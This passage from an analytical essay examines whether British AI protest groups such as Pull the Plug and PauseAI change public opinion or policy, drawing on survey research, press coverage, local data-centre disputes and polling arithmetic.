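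The press might also be kinder to Pull the Plug than it was to Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues noticed that the Daily Mail, which called Just Stop Oil activists "eco-zealots" in hundreds of articles, wrote quite warmly about people who sawed down cameras enforcing London's charge on polluting vehicles. The paper apparently objected more to the cause than to the lawbreaking. Newspapers are also in dispute with AI companies over the use of their articles, and in February 2025 papers across the political spectrum ran the same front-page campaign against the government's copyright plans. Some of them might sympathise with a group that interrupts an Nvidia executive.

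Pull the Plug's obscurity is probably a disadvantage. Someone who first hears of the group because it disrupted a dinner has nothing else to judge it by, much like a participant reading about a fictional group in an experiment. But the dinner disruption inconvenienced only the guests. Feinberg and colleagues defined extreme protest as action that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, and few members of the public will feel harmed by an interrupted after-dinner speech. A blocked motorway is much more annoying, which is a large part of why it makes the news.

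### Which complaints about AI make people act?

There doesn't seem to be any published experiment comparing disruptive and lawful protests about AI. Research on AI campaigns is mostly about messages. In a funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab said there was virtually no research on turning worry about AI into action and asked for $52,750 to help fill the gap.

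The Lab ran a trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. According to the technology founder's essay, participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of 100 suggests the index scores each harm relative to the highest-scoring one, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as intentions.

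Transformer saw research from Social Change Lab around the same time and reported that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. It is unclear whether this was the same study. The finding fits an older survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), in which 71% of people were concerned about autonomous weapons, almost the highest figure for any of 17 uses of AI. But seeing a threat doesn't necessarily give people a way to act on it. A resident can object to a data centre at a council meeting, but it is much less obvious how she could stop a foreign army from buying drones.

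Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and also found that existential risk motivated them least. But jobs and children motivated them most, rather than the environment, so the two studies support different campaign messages.

Both results seem to favour Pull the Plug's approach over PauseAI's, but PauseAI appears to have drawn more people in late 2026. Mills put its November rally at around 1,000 people and Pull the Plug's December march, which had a much broader list of complaints, at hundreds. An average adult's reaction to a paragraph about extinction may be a poor guide to turnout, because a march needs only a tiny, very committed minority. A thousand people is about one in 55,000 adults in Britain. Broad appeal matters more for petitions, elections and local planning disputes.

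Campaigns about AI have most clearly changed decisions in local disputes. The essay cites an estimate that community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data centre construction in the United States in 2025. In one Pennsylvania town, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures stopped a project. These campaigners mostly used lawful methods against specific projects, and local officials needed their votes. Some of the stalled projects may have had other problems, such as a lack of grid connections.

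Claims that protest changes national policy need more caution. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945, but it is hard to judge that record without knowing how many groups tried and failed. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of facial recognition. An article by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence (2025) says the outcry forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology, but San Francisco had already passed its ban in May 2019.

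### Did the dinner or the marches change anything?

No one has published a measurement of the disruption's effect on public opinion, Pull the Plug's membership or government policy, and there is no sign that a minister responded to it. It also seems to have attracted very little press coverage, much less than the Greenpeace protest in Berlin the same month, which Stanciuc reported within hours. But Jensen Huang is far more famous than most Nvidia executives, and journalists were already watching his speech.

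The February march did better. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK listed coverage in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal, among others. That is impressive for a march of about 300 people that disrupted little besides traffic. It is unclear whether the coverage changed anyone's mind or brought Pull the Plug new members.

An ordinary opinion poll couldn't have detected an effect from the disruption of the dinner. Suppose 5% of adults heard about it, which is generous, and support for regulating AI changed by ten percentage points among them, which would be enormous. National support would change by half a point (5% × 10). To detect a change that small reliably, a pollster would need to question roughly 157,000 people before the dinner and another 157,000 afterwards, whereas most British polls question about 2,000.

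Pull the Plug could test whether the protest attracted supporters by comparing its daily sign-ups and donations in the weeks before and after the dinner. A sudden jump would be fairly good evidence that it did, provided nothing else had put AI in the news that week. The group doesn't appear to have published those figures.
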